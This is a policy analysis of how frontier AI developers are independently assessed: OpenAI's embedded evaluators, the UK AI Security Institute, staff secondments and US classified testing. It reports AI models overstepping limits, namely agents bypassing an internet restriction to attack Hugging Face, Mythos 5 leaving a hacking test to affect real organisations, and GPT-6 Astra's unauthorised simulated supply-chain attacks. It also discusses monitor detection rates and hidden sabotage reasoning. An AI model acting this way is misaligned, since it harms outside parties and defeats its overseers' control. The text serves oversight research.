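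One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but assessors would first have to agree on what counts as an attempt. The models that attacked Hugging Face got around a restriction on internet access, which sounds like subverting a control. But they were acting recklessly to complete a task during a test, and may not have had any wider aim of escaping control. Apollo and OpenAI should decide whether cases like this count before looking at the evidence, or they could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the claim.

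Logs with no incidents also need careful interpretation. Suppose that OpenAI's monitors cover 80% of what its internal agents do, and flag half of the attempts at subversion within that 80%. They would then catch 40% of all attempts. If the agents had made three independent attempts, the chance that the monitors flagged none of them would be

(1 − 0.4)³ ≈ 22%

With full coverage and a 90% detection rate, the chance would be only 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assessor needs to measure the monitors' coverage and detection rate before being much reassured by an empty log.

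This measurement would also help test the claim about detecting a model's reasoning. An assessor could have a model carry out authorised sabotage and record how often its chain of thought reveals the plan. If the model regularly sabotages the task while its written reasoning shows no sign of it, the claim is false. The assessor would also want to know whether OpenAI had ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text in training, as Anthropic accidentally did.

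In October, Apollo wanted developers to be able to say that subversive reasoning "would be detected". OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's own November post use the weaker word "detectable". Reasoning is detectable if a model writes down its plan, even if nobody reads it, but an unread plan would not have helped Hugging Face.

### What the assessors may publish

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

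This rule is good but hard to enforce, because a damaging finding about how OpenAI trains its models will almost always also involve confidential details. Readers could get Apollo's conclusion but few of the reasons for it, as happened with METR's report on Anthropic.

The rule about employees is more unusual. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests that it is correct or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a safety alert because a launch was close. Apollo could publish this if it found the alert in the monitoring records and proof of why nobody had acted on it. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's account.

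There are decent reasons for this rule. Employees speculate and misremember, and an assessor shouldn't present a casual remark as established fact. A formal statement also makes the company answerable if the information is wrong. But the rule works worst when staff and management disagree. If an employee told an assessor that OpenAI had given a misleading answer, the assessor would need either separate proof or the company's confirmation to publish that claim.

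OpenAI also has some control over who speaks to the assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly, particularly so soon after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff.

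Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, so this rule keeps from the public the findings that would be hardest to get elsewhere. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It can also publish what further access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, so readers will know something about what it could not see.

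### The September pledge and the White House Accord

Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive made a similar pledge. Transluce says its own access is not comparable.

OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds the claim about the Accord plausible, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. If Mowshowitz is right on both points, companies can satisfy the Accord's commitment on evaluators by doing considerably less than Altman pledged.

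Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a substantial gap because, unlike employees, they can't search old conversations to find out whether anyone raised a problem, so they have to know which question to ask. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

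By early December, Apollo was complaining too. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

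It is hard to say who is right about the scope without seeing the agreement and the two sides' correspondence. If Meinke is right, Apollo could still refute the claim about training by finding a bad incentive in the part it was allowed to study, but it could not confirm the claim, because there might be a bad incentive in one of the other parts.

### The case for starting small

OpenAI has a reasonable case for a limited pilot. As the company told NPR, there are no settled standards for embedded assessments, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. People working inside a developer are also likely to come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk, including supervision and limits on what evaluators can take away, but a company would need some practice to make them work. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also started small.

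A narrow question can also produce a better answer, because six people with access to everything at OpenAI might spend much of their four months working out where to look. Mowshowitz points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to make these agreements.

These are good arguments for a first stage, as long as a second follows. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by setting a date for wider access and saying what would have to go well first. Apollo alleges that the pilot's scope shrank after it began, which would be a step in the wrong direction.

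The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets a more demanding standard. More than 100 people signed this open letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several people who work for evaluators and would benefit from its proposals. OpenAI does well on the request for several organisations with different expertise, but falls short on access. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. They would also allow redactions only to protect critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only through a time-limited process. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redaction of any non-public information.

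### Whether the assessments can produce useful evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) names three ways embedded evaluation could achieve little. The evaluators might lack the access they need, they might have too few resources, or their findings might have little influence on decisions about developing new models.

Access is the main weakness of OpenAI's pilot. Resources look better, at least for Apollo. Its six people over four months amount to two person-years of work, about four times what METR put into its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic.

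It is less clear how much the findings will influence OpenAI. Transluce's full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which has some authority over the company, but the terms Transluce describes do not commit OpenAI to change anything in response. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and a plan for doing so, then report on its progress. This would place little burden on OpenAI and would let outsiders see whether the assessments had changed anything.

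Another useful test is whether the assessors' access produced evidence, as the title of a think tank article from Brookings suggests (*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). Assessors can spend months inside a company without producing evidence for the claim that people care about. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests judging any experiment by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

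For OpenAI's pilot, the answers to these questions are fairly modest. METR will examine one training run, so a good result would be little evidence about the next one. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent, there will be more reason to take their results seriously, but a model could still fail the tests. Apollo comes closest to directly answering whether a model is working against its developers, provided Apollo gets enough access to assess all four claims.

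Depth of access also doesn't reliably predict how much the public will learn. Goodfire may see more of what happens inside OpenAI's models than the other three assessors, but it will report mainly to OpenAI. Transluce has only six weeks and cannot publish anything about unreleased models, yet its report could let outside researchers judge for the first time whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests are any good.

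## The UK AI Security Institute and staff moved from companies to government

METR, Apollo Research and the other private assessors see only what a company agrees to show them. Britain's experience suggests that a state can get money and skilled staff fairly easily, but has much the same trouble as a non-profit in getting access, even though it has intelligence agencies to advise it and the power to pass laws.

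### How the Institute gets its models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe. The government created it in November 2023 out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. Its 2025 job advertisements listed a technical staff of over 100 and a budget of £66 million a year. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Private evaluators are catching up in funding, as METR recently raised money on a similar scale.

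The Institute tells recruits that they will have "priority access to top models". That access depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could give it that power.

Leading companies agreed in principle to government testing at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that most had still not shared their models with the Institute before release. The Institute published its first reports on tests of named, unreleased models at the end of 2024. They covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it tested jointly with its American counterpart. It has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Google DeepMind partnership is a memorandum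 of understanding, which usually states what two parties intend without creating a legal duty.

In the two years to December 2025, the Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has since published results on at least eight newer ones, including Claude Mythos Preview and China's Kimi K3. Some of this testing didn't need any company's cooperation. In 2026 the Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks.

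### What it tests and what it tells the public

The Institute mainly studies cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and the strength of companies' safeguards. It also tests whether models would sabotage safety research, and it has attacked the monitors that companies use on their own internal AI agents. Few outsiders could do some of this work even with permission. For example, the Institute found that raising an agent's computing limit in a test changes how capable the agent appears. A researcher with $1,000 in API credits would reach that limit quickly.

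The Institute gives developers more detail than it gives the public. It tests models before and after release and works with companies to fix the weaknesses it finds, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Keeping the details of these weaknesses from the public is as easy to defend as Anthropic's silence about unpatched software flaws.

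The Institute has also withheld information that would not help an attacker. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colours. Another government summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still bypass every system's safeguards, and protection "still varies across companies". A hospital choosing a supplier would want to know which companies had weaker protection.

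The Institute names models more often now, even when the results are unflattering. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacking a target by corrupting software it relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. As of October 2026, its list of publications included separate reports on the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but nothing comparable on whether a named frontier model from 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing detailed results on that subject could be dangerous. Stating whether a model had passed a fixed threshold would be much less so, and legislators could use that information.

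The Institute does not approve models or decide whether a company may release them. Its findings affect a release only if the company acts on them.

### The test of Mythos 5

One of the Institute's most informative results came from a test that went wrong. The Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

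The behaviour occurred in nine of the 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%, so the behaviour was common in this setting and unlikely to be a fluke. The figure is a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere, because all the runs used the same kind of challenge and ordinary customers don't get the model without its safeguards. The Institute had set out to measure how well Mythos 5 could hack, but it learned more about how the model behaves when nothing stops it from leaving the test.

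The Institute published an incident report on 4 August. On 23 October, it and Anthropic each published an investigation into why the model had done this. Two organisations could therefore each interpret the same events, which rarely happens with evidence from inside a company. This was possible partly because the Institute had run the test itself and had its own record of what the model did. METR, by contrast, needed Anthropic's permission to publish what it learned from the company's records. Anthropic still had an advantage in explaining the behaviour, because only it had the training records.

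Since the incident, the Institute has stopped leaving internet access on by default and has tightened security around its tests, though it says some of this work is unfinished.

### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a group of approved partners. A week later the Financial Times reported that the Institute had not tested it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic had never before left the Institute out of its pre-release testing (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

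On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico offered an explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. They cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

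The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. The senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Asked why, the official began, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the Institute had previously tested Anthropic's models before their release despite that policy.

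In June, the American government temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the government was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Reports of a settlement appeared on 11 October. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and that the Institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Neither government appears to have published any terms, but access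 did resume, because the Institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model that considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, because the reported reversal came 40 days after the model's launch, too late for the Institute to test the model before release.

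The effect on other models is less clear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's story. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models. If that is right, METR, an American non-profit, tested Opus 5.5 before its release and the British government did not. The Institute could still have studied the released versions like any other customer, but it would have lost the chance to influence their release, and probably also access to versions without safeguards.

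The White House had a reasonable argument for going first. A model that can find flaws in most software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and American agencies run a lot of software. But testing a model in a restricted environment is different from deploying it, and the Institute could have tested at the same time as the Americans. The two governments' institutes had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 only two months earlier.

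The episode also showed that the existing agreements did little to protect the Institute's access to models. In April 2024 Britain and the United States had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and the companies had voluntary arrangements with the Institute. A request from a third party was enough to interrupt these arrangements without any company breaking the law. In its launch announcement, which Stan quotes, Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to give access to more partners at home and abroad. The public learned from journalists that the Institute had not tested the model.

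The Institute's staff, computing power and good record with this family of models did not help it during those weeks. A minister's lobbying restored its access, an option that a non-profit in the same position would not have had.

A legal right of access would not have solved the whole problem either. If Parliament had barred companies from selling a model in Britain until the Institute had tested it, the Institute might have gained access to Opus 5.5. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so the ban would have given it no reason to submit that model.

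Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the Institute should rely less on pre-release testing, support British companies that test AI, and do more research on problems such as verifying what AI developers are doing. Several other national institutes already use the Institute's open-source testing software, Inspect, which the US government cannot withdraw. The plan is a sensible precaution, but better software would not have helped the Institute learn anything about Mythos 5.1.

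### Joint exercises of the national institutes

Other governments can take part in shared tests, but many do so without gaining the ability to repeat them. An international network of ten national institutes published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and Adan and colleagues examined what each member did. In every exercise, the institutes that led it also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The United States helped lead the first exercise and was absent from the third, which Singapore and Britain led.

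Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third, which concerned AI agents. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three. Kenya's staff wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's researchers, who were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, did not control it.

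Adan and colleagues could not tell from the records whether Kenya and Canada had chosen these roles. Canada is rich, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the reason, a government that has only written questions or checked translations will struggle to dispute a result, because it can't rerun the test with one thing changed.

### Three ways to move people

Governments can also try to gain companies' knowledge by bringing in their staff. A secondment is a temporary posting after which the employee is expected to return, though news reports often use the word for any such move. This section distinguishes three arrangements.

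| Arrangement | Employer during the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A company lends an employee to government | The company | The US Army's Detachment 201 comes close |
| A government places an official inside a company | The government | Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants |
| A government hires a former employee | The government | Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung at the Institute |

The Institute has relied mainly on hiring. Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist, a post he has since left. Leung worked on governance at OpenAI, became the Institute's chief technology officer in 2024, and was promoted to vice-chair on 23 September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Institute attracts such people even though it pays less than the companies do.

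People also move from government to companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year, Rishi Sunak, who had founded the British institute as prime minister, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that vetted such appointments told Sunak not to lobby the government for either company for two years after he left office.

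Formal secondments from frontier developers to the bodies that test their models seem to be very rare, and there is no well-documented public case. The best-known secondment schemes mostly exclude such secondments.

The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies exchange staff with state and local governments, universities and certain non-profits for up to two years, extendable to four. An agency could use it to borrow a computer science professor, but not an engineer from a for-profit company. The EU AI Office can use seconded national experts, who usually come from member states' public administrations and cannot come from AI companies. Their home employers keep paying their salaries, and the European Commission pays them an allowance.

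Detachment 201 is closer to a loan of staff from industry. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. All four kept their jobs and were to spend at most a few weeks a year advising the Army on adopting technology. Three days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. People understandably asked whether the two were connected, but there is no evidence that they were. The scheme may help the Army buy and use AI, but it was never meant to assess whether OpenAI's models are dangerous.

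A separate American law lets companies lend staff to the Defense Department while continuing to pay them. It bars these employees from seeing non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their own company. The rule is sound for most work, but it would make lent employees nearly useless for testing frontier models, because a rival's unreleased model is such information.

### A secondee and a former employer's model

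Suppose an engineer has spent four years at a developer, Company A, teaching models to use hacking tools. A government institute borrows the engineer for a year to help assess new models from Company A and its rival, Company B. The figures below are illustrative.

The engineer's most valuable skill is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The institute's own staff get each model to solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The engineer notices that the software around the models cuts off long commands, rewrites that software, and gets each model to solve 45%. This gives the institute a much better estimate of the danger, and it requires no secrets, because any good engineer with the same experience could do it.

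Confidentiality becomes a problem if the engineer knows, for example, that Company A trained its model on tasks very similar to the institute's, so that 45% overstates the model's ability. The engineer's contract probably forbids saying so, and the institute may then publish a score that the engineer knows is too high. A colleague could send both companies the same list of questions about their training, as METR did with its assurance checklist, but the engineer could not suggest a question without hinting at the problem. Company A could sign a waiver that lets the engineer use this knowledge for the assessment.

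The engineer also has money at stake. If they own £2 million of shares in Company A, and a harsh report would cut the company's value by 5%, publishing it would cost them £100,000, perhaps a year's public-sector salary. Someone who left Company A on bad terms, or who hopes to join Company B next, might instead be too hard on Company A.

An engineer who returns to Company A after a year's secondment to the institute would remember the institute's private test questions and how well Company B's unreleased model did on them. Company A could then train its next model to pass those tests, even unintentionally. Company B would foresee this and might refuse to share its model. This risk probably does more than any legal restriction to explain why such secondments are rare, because the institute needs every developer's trust.

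The institute could recuse the engineer from anything involving Company A, but this can make Company A, the engineer's own employer, look safer than Company B. If the engineer works only on Company B's model, that model scores 45% and Company A's scores 30%, although the two are equally capable. To avoid this, the engineer could improve the testing software before anyone runs it on either model, and colleagues without ties to either company could then run the tests and write the conclusions.

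Recusal also gets harder as an institute hires more people from the same few companies. If a team of twelve has four people from each of three developers, every assessment of one of those developers loses a third of the team. If the only two specialists in a subject both came from Company A, the institute has to choose between a conflict of interest and a weak test when it assesses Company A's models.

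When an engineer moves from an AI company to government, paying them from public funds is worth doing because it removes their most direct dependence on the company. It does nothing about their shares, which they would have to sell, or their expectation of going back. A cooling-off period, in which someone must wait before assessing a former employer or joining a company they have assessed, deals better with the engineer's hopes for a future job. But the wait can erode their skill, because knowledge of how to get the most from a frontier model can go out of date within a year.

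Most of these problems are smaller when the institute hires the engineer outright. The engineer still has old confidentiality duties and friendships, but has no employer to return to, and the institute can require them to sell their shares as a condition of the job.

### What other regulators' experience suggests

Aircraft certification is a fairly direct warning about having people assess their own employer. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on its behalf. These employees have the necessary skill and access, but they also report to managers at Boeing. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of these employees reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

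The prospect of a future job can also influence officials' decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied American patent examiners who later joined law firms. The examiners had granted more patents to the firms that eventually hired them, and had also been more lenient towards other firms that might plausibly have hired them. The extra patents appeared to be of lower quality. Because the study compares officials' decisions, it is stronger evidence than a count of how many officials move to industry.

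*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015), however, found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later left for private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. It also found some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington. Officials who want jobs in industry may therefore be tougher or more lenient, depending on what they think future employers value.

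AI testers probably fall between the two groups. A company that wants to find flaws in its models has good reason to hire the person who found the most, which gives testers a reason to be tough. But testers, like the patent examiners, also make many small judgements that outsiders never see, such as whether to spend another week on elicitation or whether a worrying transcript deserves a paragraph in the report. Specialists in frontier models also have only a few possible employers, far fewer than patent examiners have, and the Institute tests models from nearly all of them.

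The gain in skill still seems worth the risk when a government hires company staff outright. Without them, the Institute would have produced weaker tests, and a weak test usually makes a model look safer than it is. It is also mildly reassuring that Irving, since leaving the Institute, has told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Borrowing employees whom a company still pays is much harder to justify for assessing models, though it could be useful for building test software that everyone can inspect.

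Officials placed inside companies need different safeguards, because they may grow too close to the people they work beside, as some bank examiners did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at most operating plants and reassigns them after at most seven years. An AI institute would want a much shorter limit, because most frontier developers have been selling models for less than seven years.

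British civil servants already need permission to take some jobs after they leave, and the government can attach conditions for up to two years. A long ban on joining any developer would make it harder for the Institute to recruit, because it pays less than developers do. Recruitment would suffer less if the Institute instead published which companies its departing testers join and which of those companies' models they had assessed. Outsiders could then look for the pattern that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners.

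## Secret testing and classified briefings in the United States

In June 2026, the US government began moving its tests of frontier models from a civilian office that published results to security agencies that mostly don't publish them. Some of the new testers know things about foreign hackers that no AI company knows, so they can answer questions that METR and Apollo Research cannot. But the public can't read the results or the testing rules.

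### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and several other bodies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, has the most important role because its director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

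A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to strengthen their own defences. In return, the developer receives the agencies' assessments "as appropriate", protection for its confidential information and a say in choosing the partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

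The classified test covers only cyberattacks. It does not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, escape its developer's control or speed up AI research. Even a flawless test would therefore leave those questions to the companies and their chosen evaluators.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed out further gaps. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. A government store of sensitive details about models would also attract attackers.

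Although participation is voluntary, developers may not feel entirely free to decline. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing discussed below. It lifted the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic now has good reason to cooperate with future requests.

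### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, the White House went through the text with selected companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who described them for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

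- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either.
- It excludes open models.
- Covered models must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Employees' access to a model is limited during the review.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials said they were considering adding open-weight models later. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release. Apollo Research pointed out that outside testing of finished models would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, and testing models close to release has the same weakness.

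The limit on employees' access could be the most important part of the framework if it covers the company's own use of the model. It would then restrict internal deployment for up to a month, which no other arrangement in this field has done. If the limit covers only the copy under review, it is an ordinary security measure. People outside the process cannot tell which reading is correct without seeing the text.

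The order gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian office in the Commerce Department that used to do this testing, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until agencies had carried out the order, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The halt can't have been complete, because CAISI and Britain's institute published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that summer. But the public now has much less access to US government assessments of American models.

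### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from US federal agencies, which must release them unless an exemption applies. On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy used the Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. It made the same request about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House had launched in July to coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws.

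Three weeks later, no agency had produced any records, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which later asked companies to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had tested them, replied that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

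The organisation asked for what it called the "procedural and contractual architecture", meaning who takes part, on what terms, and how the government decides who gets early access. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. This distinction is sensible, because an attacker might benefit from knowing exactly which hacking tasks a model failed but would learn little from the rules on who may take part.

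The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages in September, but officials had redacted nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 30 October, the government identified 30 records, 60 pages in all, that matched a narrower version of the request, and withheld every page. However, it also supplied an index describing each record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index, which is more informative than the 132 pages:

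| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July |
| A draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

Officials were clearing trusted partners, and so influencing who got early access to frontier models, about five weeks before they finished the framework. The framework is seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed criteria and is consistent with reports that its definitions are vague.

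The government's reasons for withholding the framework are harder to assess. One is an exemption for classified national security information, but in August a White House official reportedly conceded that the material was unclassified, adding that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been speaking loosely, or an agency may have classified the document later, which US rules allow under certain conditions even after someone has requested it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question as of early November.

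### From a company's model to a classified briefing

A classified briefing is a disclosure to officials or legislators who may see secret information but may not repeat it in public. A finding about a frontier model could reach one by the following route:

1. A company gives an agency a model, or reports something that the model has found, such as a flaw in widely used software.
2. Testers with security clearance run the model in a protected environment, using tasks based on secret information.
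3. Analysts compare the result with what they know about real attackers.
4. The agency classifies its assessment and gives the company a version that its staff may read.
5. Officials receive a briefing, and may also brief selected legislators.
6. The government issues a public warning, takes some other action, or says nothing.

Secret knowledge can add most at the third step. Suppose a model is unusually good at attacking one obscure type of industrial controller. A private evaluator might treat this as a curiosity. An NSA analyst might know that a hostile state has already entered networks that use those controllers and lacks only this ability, which would make the test result alarming. Or the analyst might know that the state has had a better tool for years, so the model adds very little to the danger.

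The fifth step depends mostly on the executive branch, and the order does not mention Congress. US law requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed about their activities, but it is not obvious that testing a company's product counts as an intelligence activity. Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the framework, even though legislators were about to decide whether to extend a law that protects companies that share cybersecurity information. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law.

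The best-documented early example concerns nuclear weapons. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing a Claude model in a top-secret environment. Anthropic and the NNSA did not publish the questions or the model's scores.

Anthropic and the NNSA later built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that Anthropic's technical staff were allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, which avoided showing customers' conversations to the government. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught about 95% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The classifier did less well in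 real use, where it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East.

This is a good result for secret cooperation. Anthropic would have struggled to write the list by itself, and the NNSA found a way to pass on useful knowledge without revealing weapon designs. The public also got a few figures about the safeguard, but did not learn how much the model could have helped a weapons programme without it.

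### Why some tests have to be secret

The case for secret testing is strongest for nuclear weapons. American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A private evaluator therefore can't simply hire a physicist, write a realistic set of questions and publish the answers. An evaluator without clearance may not be able to tell whether a model's answer is right.

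Secrecy can also keep a test useful. If an agency publishes its hacking tasks, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will be too high. Publishing the exact threshold could tempt a developer to present a model that falls just below it. A detailed report on a successful attack could help people repeat it, as with the unpatched flaws that Anthropic withheld after testing Mythos Preview.

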